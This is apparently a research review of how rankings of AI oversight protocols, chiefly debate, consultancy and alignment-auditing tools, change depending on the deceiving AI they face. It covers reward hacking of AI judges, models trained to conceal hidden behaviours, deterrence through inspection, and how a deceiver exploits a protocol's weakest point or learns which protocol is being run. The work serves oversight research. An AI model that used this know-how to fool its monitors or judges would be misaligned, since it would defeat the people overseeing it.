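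In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a very strong player would have few serious weaknesses. Go seemed a good place to find such a player, because cycles in the games that Czarnecki and colleagues studied mostly shrank as skill increased. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal values.

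The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding harmful passes and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of its stones be captured. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, this attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

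Both attackers are weak Go players who lose to amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. An evaluator who pooled the strongest available players would have ranked KataGo first and left out the one kind of opponent that reliably beats it. Filtering a pool of deceivers by general ability could likewise remove the ones that reliably beat an oversight protocol.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended version, which raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% using 8% as much compute as the defence. A different attacker learned to induce KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against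 a version searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But an attacker trained further against it won 90% of games, using 26% of the compute spent training that version. Another attacker, which had never played against the intermediate versions, won 81% using less than 5%. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and a newly adapted attacker won 78% of games against it.

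The final nine-round version improved on the original KataGo, but scoring it against the earlier attackers would have greatly exaggerated the improvement and made it look robust. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources compared with finding a new one, so good results against a published list of attacks are weak evidence of how well a system will withstand the next attack.

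### Evenly matched agents

Two agents can differ greatly in exploitability even when they are almost evenly matched against each other. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studies Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game designed for AI competitions. The champion, ByteRL, picks its moves without searching ahead. Rubin built an agent that samples the cards its opponent might hold and searches for a good turn. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

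Rubin then trained an attacker against each agent until its win rate stopped rising. The win rate settled at 90.1% against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent. The comparison is imperfect because Rubin ran only one attack per agent and used different settings for the search agent in the direct matches and in the attack. But the attacker also won only 69.3% against a second setting of the search agent, so the difference from ByteRL probably isn't an accident of one run.

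Sometimes a worst-case test shows no difference between agents. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play competitive Pokémon with 1, 3, 10 or 30 different teams. For each number of teams, they trained an exploiter against the agent with the highest Elo rating. All four exploiters ended up winning about 100% of their games. One of the exploited agents had beaten a player who had qualified for the world championships.

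The four agents tie at the worst possible exploitability. Direct matches separate them, though the order depends on the teams. The agent trained on one team won 92 of 100 games against the agent trained on 30 when both used a team they had practised with, but only 33 with unfamiliar teams. Agents trained on a single team can also be hard to rank against each other. Three of them formed a cycle in which each beat one of the others, with results of 83 to 17, 83 to 17 and 62 to 38.

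Training against a varied population of opponents may reduce exploitability without removing it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained this way to play the fighting game Street Fighter. Almost all were harder to exploit than an agent trained in the single-player game, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

### The player who always resigns

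Timbers and colleagues point out a serious flaw in exploitability as a measure of skill. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is better than a program that always resigns, but the two are equally exploitable, because an opponent who knows that line wins every game against either. In a game without chance or hidden information, a program that always makes the same move in the same position either withstands every line of play or loses every time to at least one. The many programs that lose to some line therefore all get the same exploitability score, however well they play otherwise.

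The same thing could happen with oversight. A protocol that one obscure trick always defeats has a worst-case score of zero, and so does a judge who accepts every answer, even though nobody would think them equally good.

Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how hard an exploit is to learn, for example by how much training it takes. When they attacked their own Go program, the exploiter always succeeded eventually, but it took much longer when the program searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues report the attacker's training and playing time alongside its win rate. A high win rate alone doesn't show an exploit, since someone could also beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer.

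Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a program. It should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, it should take an attacker a lot of computing to learn to beat, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by thinking for longer. Their nine-round defence lost most games to one attacker, but it looks better on the last standard. That attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched eight times as many positions, and training the attacker further didn't help. By contrast, the attacker trained against the undefended KataGo had quickly learned to beat deeper search. Still, another attacker won 42% of games against the defended program at a far greater depth of search.

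Effort is harder to measure than a win rate because it depends on the attacker's method and starting point. The attack that took 8% as much effort as the defence, for instance, began with a program that already knew the ring trick. The effort needed can also drop sharply once somebody has found an exploit. Human experts copied the ring attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the attack worked on other Go programs with no further training.

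Reporting how much effort it takes to find an exploit makes most sense for an overseer who expects deceivers to have limited time and no access to earlier successes. It is less reassuring for a developer who trains an AI on a judge's verdicts, because that training may itself be a long, developer-funded search for exploits.

### Reporting both measures

Some researchers report both an average and a worst case. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, which describes SearchBot, a program that plays the seven-player board game Diplomacy. SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous online games, compared with 14.3% for an average player. Gray and colleagues consider results against the human population the most important measure, but they note that people might copy a successful bot, which would give others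 a reason to learn to exploit its style.

Gray and colleagues invited two leading players to play repeatedly against six copies of SearchBot. The experts averaged 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against six copies of an earlier bot. A trained exploiter would have been a harder test, but SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, so the training would have required too much computation. Gray and colleagues instead trained an exploiter against a faster, weaker imitation, and the exploiter scored at least 42%. SearchBot itself is almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation, but by an unknown amount. Protocols with human judges are also slow, so training an exploiter against them runs into the same problem.

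Another of their programs is a specialist that always plays the best response to a model of ordinary human play. It scored 69.3% against six copies of that model, while SearchBot scored 52.7%. But it averaged 11.1% against six SearchBots, and SearchBot averaged 17.2% against six copies of it.

Lanctot and colleagues combine the two measures for their rock-paper-scissors bots by subtracting a bot's loss to the opponent that beats it by the most from its average score. They argue that a good player should both win points and resist attack. Weighting the two equally is only a convention, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest that other settings may call for different weights. For the invented protocols, subtracting exploitability from average score in the same way gives these results.

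| Average score minus exploitability (invented figures) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each original deceiver | 24.2 | 47.5 | 39.2 | B |
| Two extra crude liars | 40.2 | 50.2 | 43.2 | B |
| Two extra patient liars | 10.2 | 48.2 | 27.2 | B |
| One of each, with the forger | 39.8 | 16.0 | 48.5 | C |

Each of the first three pools had a different winner under the plain average, but B wins all three under the combined score. Clones can still change the result because half of the score is an average, but it takes nine crude liars to put A first, whereas two were enough under the plain average. A single forger still moves B from first to last.

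## Do comparisons of oversight protocols change when the deceiver changes?

The invented table shows that a new set of deceivers can reverse a ranking of protocols. But real protocols might differ so much that they would rank the same against almost any deceiver. To test this, researchers have to run at least two protocols against at least two deceivers, with the same judge and questions. Few have done so. Most published experiments compare debate with consultancy, and most either use a single deceiver or change something else along with the deceiver.

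### How often the AI argues for a false answer

Let *d* be the share of questions on which the AI argues for a false answer. Let *t* be the judge's accuracy when the AI argues for the true answer, and *f* the judge's accuracy when it argues for the false one. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − *d*)*t* + *df*.

In consultancy, *t* is usually higher than *f*, because judges tend to believe the only expert they hear. Accuracy therefore falls as *d* rises. In a debate with assigned answers, both answers have an advocate on every question, so *d* matters much less.

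In the protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Here *t* is 100% and *f* is zero, so accuracy is the share of questions on which the AI tells the truth. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A debate protocol with 84% accuracy, the figure that Michael and colleagues measured with human experts, would beat OpenTrust only if the AI were wrong on more than 16% of questions.

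OpenTrust is a thought experiment, but Kenton and colleagues observed a milder version of the same reversal in 2024. They tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When they assigned the answers, giving consultants the wrong one half the time, debate beat consultancy on every task. They then let the AI choose which answer to defend, with a second debater arguing against it in debate. Judges did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy when the AI chose correctly, but much better when it chose wrongly, because the consultant convinced them just as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

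Some invented figures show how this could affect a ranking. Suppose judges believe the consultant 80% of the time whether or not it is right, so that *t* is 80% and *f* is 20%. For debate, suppose *t* is 75% and *f* is 45%. Consultancy is then more accurate when the AI is wrong on less than one sixth of questions, and debate is more accurate when the AI is wrong on more. The winner could therefore differ between types of task if the AI is wrong more often on some than on others.

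In these experiments, nobody told the AI to choose a false answer, so its false answers were mistakes rather than deception. The result still matters for deception because a judge has to reject a false answer regardless of why the AI gave it.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed agent score difference so that a protocol's score would not depend on *d*. As described in the first section, it compares how much the judge believes the AI when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer the AI argues for, so the AI gains nothing by telling the truth.

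For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. This score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the earlier example of 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.4 instead of 0.29.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Difference in the judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
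| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

A judge working alone never hears from the AI, so its score only measures how strongly the judge already favoured the true answers. Consultancy did far worse, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

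The experiment was small, with 100 mathematics questions, one judge (GPT-4o mini) and five agents made from three language models, two of which also ran with a calculator. Consultancy's deficit is probably too large to be due to chance, but debate's lead over the judge alone is only seven to nine percentage points.

The scores in the table are averages over the five agents. The judge alone scores the same whichever agent is tested, but the score for one-sided argument rose with the agent's persuasiveness. Since the two averages are almost equal, one-sided argument probably beats the judge alone with some agents and loses to it with others.

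Agent score difference removes the effect of how often the AI lies, but it still depends on how well the AI lies. The experimenters instructed a model to make the false arguments, and these may not resemble the arguments of an AI with its own reasons to deceive.

### More persuasive deceivers

Michael and colleagues' comparison in 2023 was an early sign that the deceiver's skill might matter. Debate had a ten-point lead over consultancy with human experts, but the lead disappeared when GPT-4 replaced them. The experts had been good at misleading judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. If GPT-4 was worse at obscuring evidence, an opponent who could point it out had less to add. But GPT-4 also replaced the honest debaters, so a weaker defence of the truth could explain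 the result equally well.

Akbir Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness more systematically in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used models of different strengths and had them pick the most convincing of several draft arguments. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge AI advice, explains that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, even when the consultants were wrong.

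In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that the AI judge in this experiment was far too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultant's answers are false, a judge that believes true and false answers equally often is correct on only half the questions. A better judge might have made consultancy look less bad.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. They also trained the debaters, instead of only choosing among their drafts, and measured the skill of each version of a debater by its win rate against other versions. According to Michael, debate was the only protocol in which greater skill produced a significant rise in judge accuracy.

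Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work. Letting debaters choose among several drafts made little difference.

Together these experiments are fairly good evidence that debate's lead over consultancy grows as the AI becomes more persuasive. They don't show what happens when only the deceiver improves. The models usually debated copies of themselves, so a more persuasive liar also faced a more persuasive opponent. A developer might not be able to match the two sides this way, for example if the AI were better at defending some kinds of falsehood than at exposing them.

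### Deceivers that train against the judge

The 2024 experiments with trained debaters measured judge accuracy on fixed questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what an AI learns when a judge's verdicts are its only reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read one AI's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The same model learned both roles, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver did not.

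The baseline's reward kept rising while its answers got worse and the judge became steadily less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. With debate, the judge's performance held up for much longer. Debate's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and the baseline's at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The gap grew after the peak because the baseline declined while debate mostly kept its accuracy.

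The ranking can therefore depend on when in training the evaluator compares the protocols. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of its training went into solving problems. An early comparison may well have favoured the baseline. The deceiver that hurts the baseline most appears only after the AI has had time to learn which wrong answers the judge accepts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also started some runs with an instruction to give wrong answers. These runs began with much lower accuracy but reached similar peak accuracy, and debate kept its advantage. This is close to the ideal design of two protocols and two deceivers, but the AI learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They describe it as a relatively mild test and leave deception learned through training to future work.

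Debate's advantage depended on how the experimenters handled the critic, which can also mislead the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge. Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will normally end with one player exploiting the judge unless experimenters restrict the players.

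Other experiments from 2026 had less favourable results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that a team led by Wells used a similar design on easier problems and found that the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by having solvers and critics choose the best of many attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it only slightly more.

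Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also looked for cycles between solver and critic by playing each against versions of the other from 5% of the training run earlier and later. The win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, and no clear cycle appeared. This is some evidence against short cycles, but a cycle in which old tricks start working again after a long interval would show up only in matches between versions much further apart.

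### Recent experiments that changed the judge instead

In most other recent work, the judge varies and the deceiver stays the same. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people with different prior beliefs as they judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate did better than consultancy in every group, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether this would hold with a different kind of deceiver.

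Carro and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and consultant, and assigned the answers it argued for. The judges were 507 people and several AI models, who answered questions about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts would know. Debate raised people's accuracy, as the first section described, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among AI judges, accuracy after debate rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. Changing the judge can evidently change whether debate helps. Nobody has tested a different deceiver in this setting.

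Elasky and colleagues came closer, with five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They measured how well the weaker model in each pair judged the stronger one's solutions, using a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual logic | 14.0 |
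| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation fits all five pairs, but that is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis.

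The experiment is hard to apply to deceivers because the solver, the critic and the judge all changed from one pair to the next, and because the solvers were trying to be right. A critic who deliberately endorsed wrong solutions would remove the condition that makes debate helpful, and might put consultancy ahead of debate, but the experiment had no such critic.

### A rating scale without cycles

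The largest comparison by number of deceivers is probably *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which Engels, Baek and colleagues had many language models play both sides of four oversight games. The overseer is called the Guard, and the AI trying to get past it is called Houdini. In Debate, the Guard is the judge. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects programs for hidden functions, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

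Each model got two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Elo formula calculates a Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the Houdini's, so it cannot describe cycles, and it ranks the Guards in the same order against every Houdini. A Guard rated 100 points above another has about 1.8 times the odds of winning, whichever Houdini they face. No set of ratings could reproduce the invented table, in which protocol A does better than B against the crude liar and worse against the patient one.

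Capability affects performance differently across the four games. In Debate, on a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better Guards but no better as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, capability helped Houdini more than the Guard. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed through a chain in which each trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, ending with an AI 400 points of general ability above the first. The success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates don't rank the protocols, because each game sets a different task. The rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are also so close that a change in the Houdinis could easily reverse their order. Stronger Houdinis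 might be enough to do this, because Houdini's rating rose with general ability in Backdoor Code but hardly rose in Wargames.

The single scale may fit these particular deceivers well. In Wargames, the models used roughly the same mix of strategies, whatever their ability. They differed more in strength than in strategy, and the scale is designed to measure strength. The win rates behind the ratings could show whether the scale fits, since large and consistent departures from the formula would mean that some Guards do well against some Houdinis and badly against others.

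### Auditing tools and hidden behaviours

The clearest reversals come from the neighbouring field of alignment auditing, which looks for hidden tendencies in a model, whereas an oversight protocol judges particular answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each target 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if one was right.

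The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. One of the additional tools, Petri, supplied summaries of test conversations that another AI had held with the target. This improved the success rate for some behaviours but not others.

| Successful runs out of 64 | Chat only | Chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Target agrees with users who are wrong | 17 | 41 |
| Target withholds information to protect animals | 60 | 37 |

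Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Investigators using Petri relied too heavily on its summaries and explored less on their own, which helped when the summaries contained the right clue and hurt when they didn't.

How the researchers trained the targets also mattered. They taught the behaviours with either documents describing them or example conversations. They also used two methods to stop the targets confessing, one of which worked better. The next table shows the average effect of five tools that examine or alter a model's internal computations.

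| Change in success rate from internal tools (percentage points) | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour taught with documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Behaviour taught with conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The targets in the top row learned the same behaviours from the same kind of documents and differed only in how they had learned to hide them. The internal tools went from better than chat alone to worse. The chat-only rate for each type of target comes from 224 runs, so a drop of three or four points could be chance, but the loss of the earlier gain is harder to explain by chance.

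The strongest tool overall had another AI write many varied prompts for the target to continue as plain text. With this tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on targets that had learned from documents. On the hardest targets, which combined conversations with the stronger training, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

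One reason may be that Sheshadri and colleagues, to save computing, refined the tools on 12 of the targets, all with the weaker training against confessing. The tools then did best on targets with that training. Some of the tools' success may reflect a good fit to the targets used in development, as with the prisoner's dilemma programs that trained on their future opponents. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on targets with many kinds of training, because nobody knows which targets will most resemble future models.

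### A comparison from computer security

Changing the opponent can also leave the ranking unchanged. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulation in which a team of AI agents defends a computer network against a scripted attacker. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran the simulation's two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, against the usual attacker and a harsher one that concentrates on causing damage. Scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

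| Average score over 100 episodes | KEEP | H-MARL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | −187 | −136 | 51 |
| Harsher attacker | −1,116 | −843 | 273 |

H-MARL lost less than KEEP against both attackers. The absolute gap was about five times as large against the harsher attacker, but the relative gap hardly changed. KEEP lost 37% more than H-MARL against the usual attacker and 32% more against the harsher one.

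The reasons for the gap changed more than its relative size. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender tries to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its instructions. KEEP restores machines more often, which accounts for about 40 of the 51 points in the first row but only about an eighth of the gap in the second. Without the penalty, the two defenders' scores would barely differ against the usual attacker but would differ clearly against the harsher one. An evaluator who had used only the usual attacker would have ranked the defenders correctly for the harsher one, but mostly because of the penalty.

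### Reversals, changed gaps and untested cases

| Comparison | What changed about the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues: debate and consultancy, AI chooses its answer | Chose the false answer instead of the true one | Reversal |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: Petri and chat only | Hidden behaviour | Reversal |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: internal tools and chat only | Training against confessing | Probable reversal |
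| Michael and colleagues: debate and consultancy | GPT-4 instead of human experts | Debate's lead disappeared |
| Khan and colleagues: debate and consultancy | More persuasive | Debate's lead grew |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues: debate and a single AI | Longer training against the judge | Debate's lead grew |
| Rice and colleagues: two network defenders | Harsher attacker | Gap grew fivefold |
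| Elasky and colleagues: debate and consultancy | Different model, but also a different judge | Lead varied, cause unclear |
| Carro and colleagues; *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Nothing | Untested |

There is good evidence that the size of a protocol's lead depends on the AI it faces, but less evidence that the ranking reverses. Debate and consultancy switch ranks only once in these experiments, between an AI that is right and one that is wrong. They never switch between two AIs that both argue for false answers.

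The debate experiments are only weak evidence that the protocol ranking is stable, because they mostly changed how strong the deceiver was. The invented protocols changed places because each deceiver exploited a different weakness. In *AuditBench*, where the targets differed in what they hid and how they had learned to hide it, reversals appeared quickly. I expect more reversals in debate experiments too, once researchers compare deceivers that use different methods.

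### What a comparison should disclose

Rice and colleagues read five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough information to compare its numbers with another table's. The three tables that ranked defenders used only the usual attacker. The challenge's organisers had tested the best agents from the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but later papers that cite the leaderboard didn't report this.

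They propose that anyone who publishes a score should disclose five things:

1. The exact version of the system, and whether it is the released one or a retrained copy.
2. How many runs there were, how the system's random choices were made, and what the reported spread measures.
3. What was scored, by what rule and in which scenario.
4. Which attacker the system faced, as a limit on every claim in the table.
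5. Whether counts of actions refer to what an agent tried to do or to what it actually did.

The second item would have helped readers of the CAGE 4 leaderboard, where the top two entries are 4.65 points apart. KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, mostly because of its own random choices. If the leaders' scores are equally noisy, the gap between them is weak evidence that the first entry is better than the second.

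Most of the list applies directly to oversight. For a debate experiment, the fourth item would include the deceiver's model and instructions, how often it argued for a false answer, and whether it had trained against the judge.

A model told to deceive may not do so. Engels and colleagues left one model out of Wargames because it refused to play, and the AI that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told to give wrong answers solved the problems correctly instead. A protocol can appear to resist deception because the model stopped trying to deceive, so experimenters should report how many false answers the judge saw.

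## Which deceivers will a protocol meet?

An experimenter can disclose everything about the deceivers in a test without knowing which deceivers the protocol will face in use. Which ones it faces depends on how the AI comes to deceive, and each possibility favours a different ranking.

The simplest assumption is that the AI lies in the same way whichever protocol the developer adopts, so the right score for a protocol is its average over a realistic pool of deceivers. Experiments that instruct a model to defend a false answer treat deceivers as fixed, as Axelrod's tournaments treated their entrants. But if the developer trains the AI on the judge's verdicts, the protocol affects which deceptions the AI learns, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this kind of training.

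An AI might also work out which protocol it faces and then choose how to deceive. Ranking protocols by their worst case assumes such an AI. Using equilibrium weights assumes an AI that knows how often the overseer uses each protocol but can't tell which one comes next.

### Training changes the pool

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a softmax rule, a standard formula for turning scores into choices, to model how often an AI will argue for the truth. If *D* is a protocol's agent score difference, meaning how much better the AI scores by arguing for the true answer, the share of truthful agents is

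e^(*D*/β) / (1 + e^(*D*/β)).

The temperature β sets how weakly the AI responds to the difference. At an infinite temperature it picks a side at random, and at zero it always picks the side that scores better. In the example from the first section, *D* is about 0.29, so the rule makes 57% of agents truthful at temperature 1 and 95% at temperature 0.1. The judge therefore rarely hears a lie at the lower temperature, even though lies are just as convincing.

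This can reverse a ranking. In the earlier invented figures, judges in consultancy believe the AI 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In debate, they believe it 75% of the time when it is right and 55% when it is wrong. If we treat these rates as the judge's probabilities, *D* is zero for consultancy and 0.31 for debate.

| Judge accuracy (invented figures) | AI wrong on 10% of questions | After selection at temperature 0.1 |
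|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 74% | 50% |
| Debate | 72% | 74% |

Consultancy's collapse comes partly from the rule, which ignores how truthful the AI was at the start. When truth and falsehood score the same, the rule makes half the agents liars, although an AI that began 90% truthful would have no incentive to change. The replicator equation accounts for the starting point. With the same amount of selection, it leaves consultancy at 74% and raises debate to 75%, so debate still overtakes consultancy, but by one point instead of 24.

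Starting with a mostly honest AI protects a developer only temporarily if the protocol favours lies. Under the replicator equation, a protocol that favoured lies by 0.29 would lower an AI's truthfulness from 90% to 34% over the same amount of training.

Training also selects among ways of lying. Suppose we apply the softmax rule to the three deceivers in the invented score table, scoring each by the logarithm of the fraction of its answers that get through. At temperature 1, each deceiver's share of the pool is then proportional to that fraction.

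| % of deceptive answers caught (invented figures) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (infinite temperature) | 55 | 53.3 | 60 | C, A, B |
| Temperature 1 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 48.3 | B, C, A |
| Temperature 0.1 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 30.0 | B, C, A |
| Temperature 0 | 20 | 45 | 30 | B, C, A |

The top row is the plain average and the bottom row is the floor, so the two rankings are opposite ends of one scale. In this table, fairly weak selection is enough to produce the worst-case order. But training can only reinforce lies that the AI tries. A deceiver that never appears during training stays out of the pool, even if it would have beaten every protocol.

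To use a table like this for a real system, an evaluator would need to know how strongly training selects for each kind of lie. Researchers have recently begun to measure such pressures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes gene frequencies, to track traits that spread during training although the reward does not target them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The team wants to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Such measurements could eventually replace the guessed temperature.

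### Deterrence and the order of moves

An AI that knows about the protocol can also decide whether deceiving is worthwhile at all. This gives the overseer a way to prevent deception without catching it, which an inspection game illustrates. An inspector checks a share *p* of answers, and every check exposes a violation if there is one. The AI gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 from a detected one and gets 0 for complying. A violation therefore earns it, on average,

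(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*,

which is negative when *p* is above 20%. If the inspector announces a rate of 21% and the AI believes it, the AI does better to comply.

A test on a fixed pool of violators would miss the benefit of deterrence. Checking 19% of answers catches 19% of their violations and checking 21% catches 21%, so the two policies look almost the same. But an AI that weighs the risk of being caught would violate in every answer at the lower rate and in none at the higher rate.

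The announcement has to be credible. Suppose that each check costs the inspector 1 and each undetected violation costs 10. Once the AI complies, the inspector can save money by not checking, which gives the AI a reason to violate again. If neither side can commit, then in equilibrium the inspector checks 20% of answers and the AI violates on 10%, which costs the inspector an average of 1 per answer. An inspector who commits to checking 21% deters violations and pays only 0.21 per answer. The inspection rates are almost identical, so nearly all of the saving comes from the commitment, which requires the developer to keep paying for checks that find nothing.

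Real protocols miss some violations, so the overseer has to run them more often than a protocol that catches every violation. In the invented table, Protocol B catches at least 45% of each deceiver's deceptive answers, so running it on just over 44% of answers deters all three. Protocol C's floor, its lowest catch rate against any deceiver, is 30%, so the overseer has to run it on just over two thirds of answers. Protocol A catches only 20% of the patient liar's deceptive answers, and even running it on every answer leaves the AI indifferent between deceiving and complying. When the AI can choose its strategy, a protocol's floor therefore determines how often the overseer must run it to deter deception.

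Deterrence works less well when a single success is worth a lot to the AI. If an undetected violation gained the AI 100 and a detected one still lost it 4, the overseer would have to catch more than 96% of violations to deter it. A larger penalty would reduce that figure, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it anyway may have little left to lose.

### Keeping the draw secret

Announcing how often each protocol will run is safe, but revealing which one will run next is not. The best mixture in the invented table, five sixths B and one sixth C, guarantees a catch rate of 50.8%. If the AI learns which protocol the overseer has drawn, each protocol falls to its floor, and the mixture catches only

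5/6 × 45 + 1/6 × 30 = 42.5%.

The overseer would do better to use B every time and catch 45%. But the mixture still beats B alone if the AI learns the draw less than 70% of the time and otherwise has no information about it.

The overseer can't hide some protocols from the AI, because the AI takes part in them. An AI in a debate sees its opponent's arguments, so it knows it isn't in a consultancy. The overseer can make the AI commit to an answer before randomly choosing the protocol, but the AI can still adapt its arguments afterwards.

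The developer can sometimes move after the AI instead of before it. Once a model's weights stop changing, the developer can study its habits and choose the protocol that works best against them. In the invented table, an overseer who knows which deceiver is coming catches at least 55%, compared with 45% for an overseer whose single protocol is known to the AI. Ranking by average works best in this situation, because the developer has observed the pool. The situation lasts only while the model's habits stay the same, and a model that can reason about its situation may change its strategy without any change to its weights.

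### Told to lie or trained to

Most tests of oversight protocols use models that experimenters have told to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on current models simulating misaligned behaviour reasonably well. Experimenters have rarely tested the same protocols against both a model told to lie and one that was rewarded in training when its lies convinced a judge.

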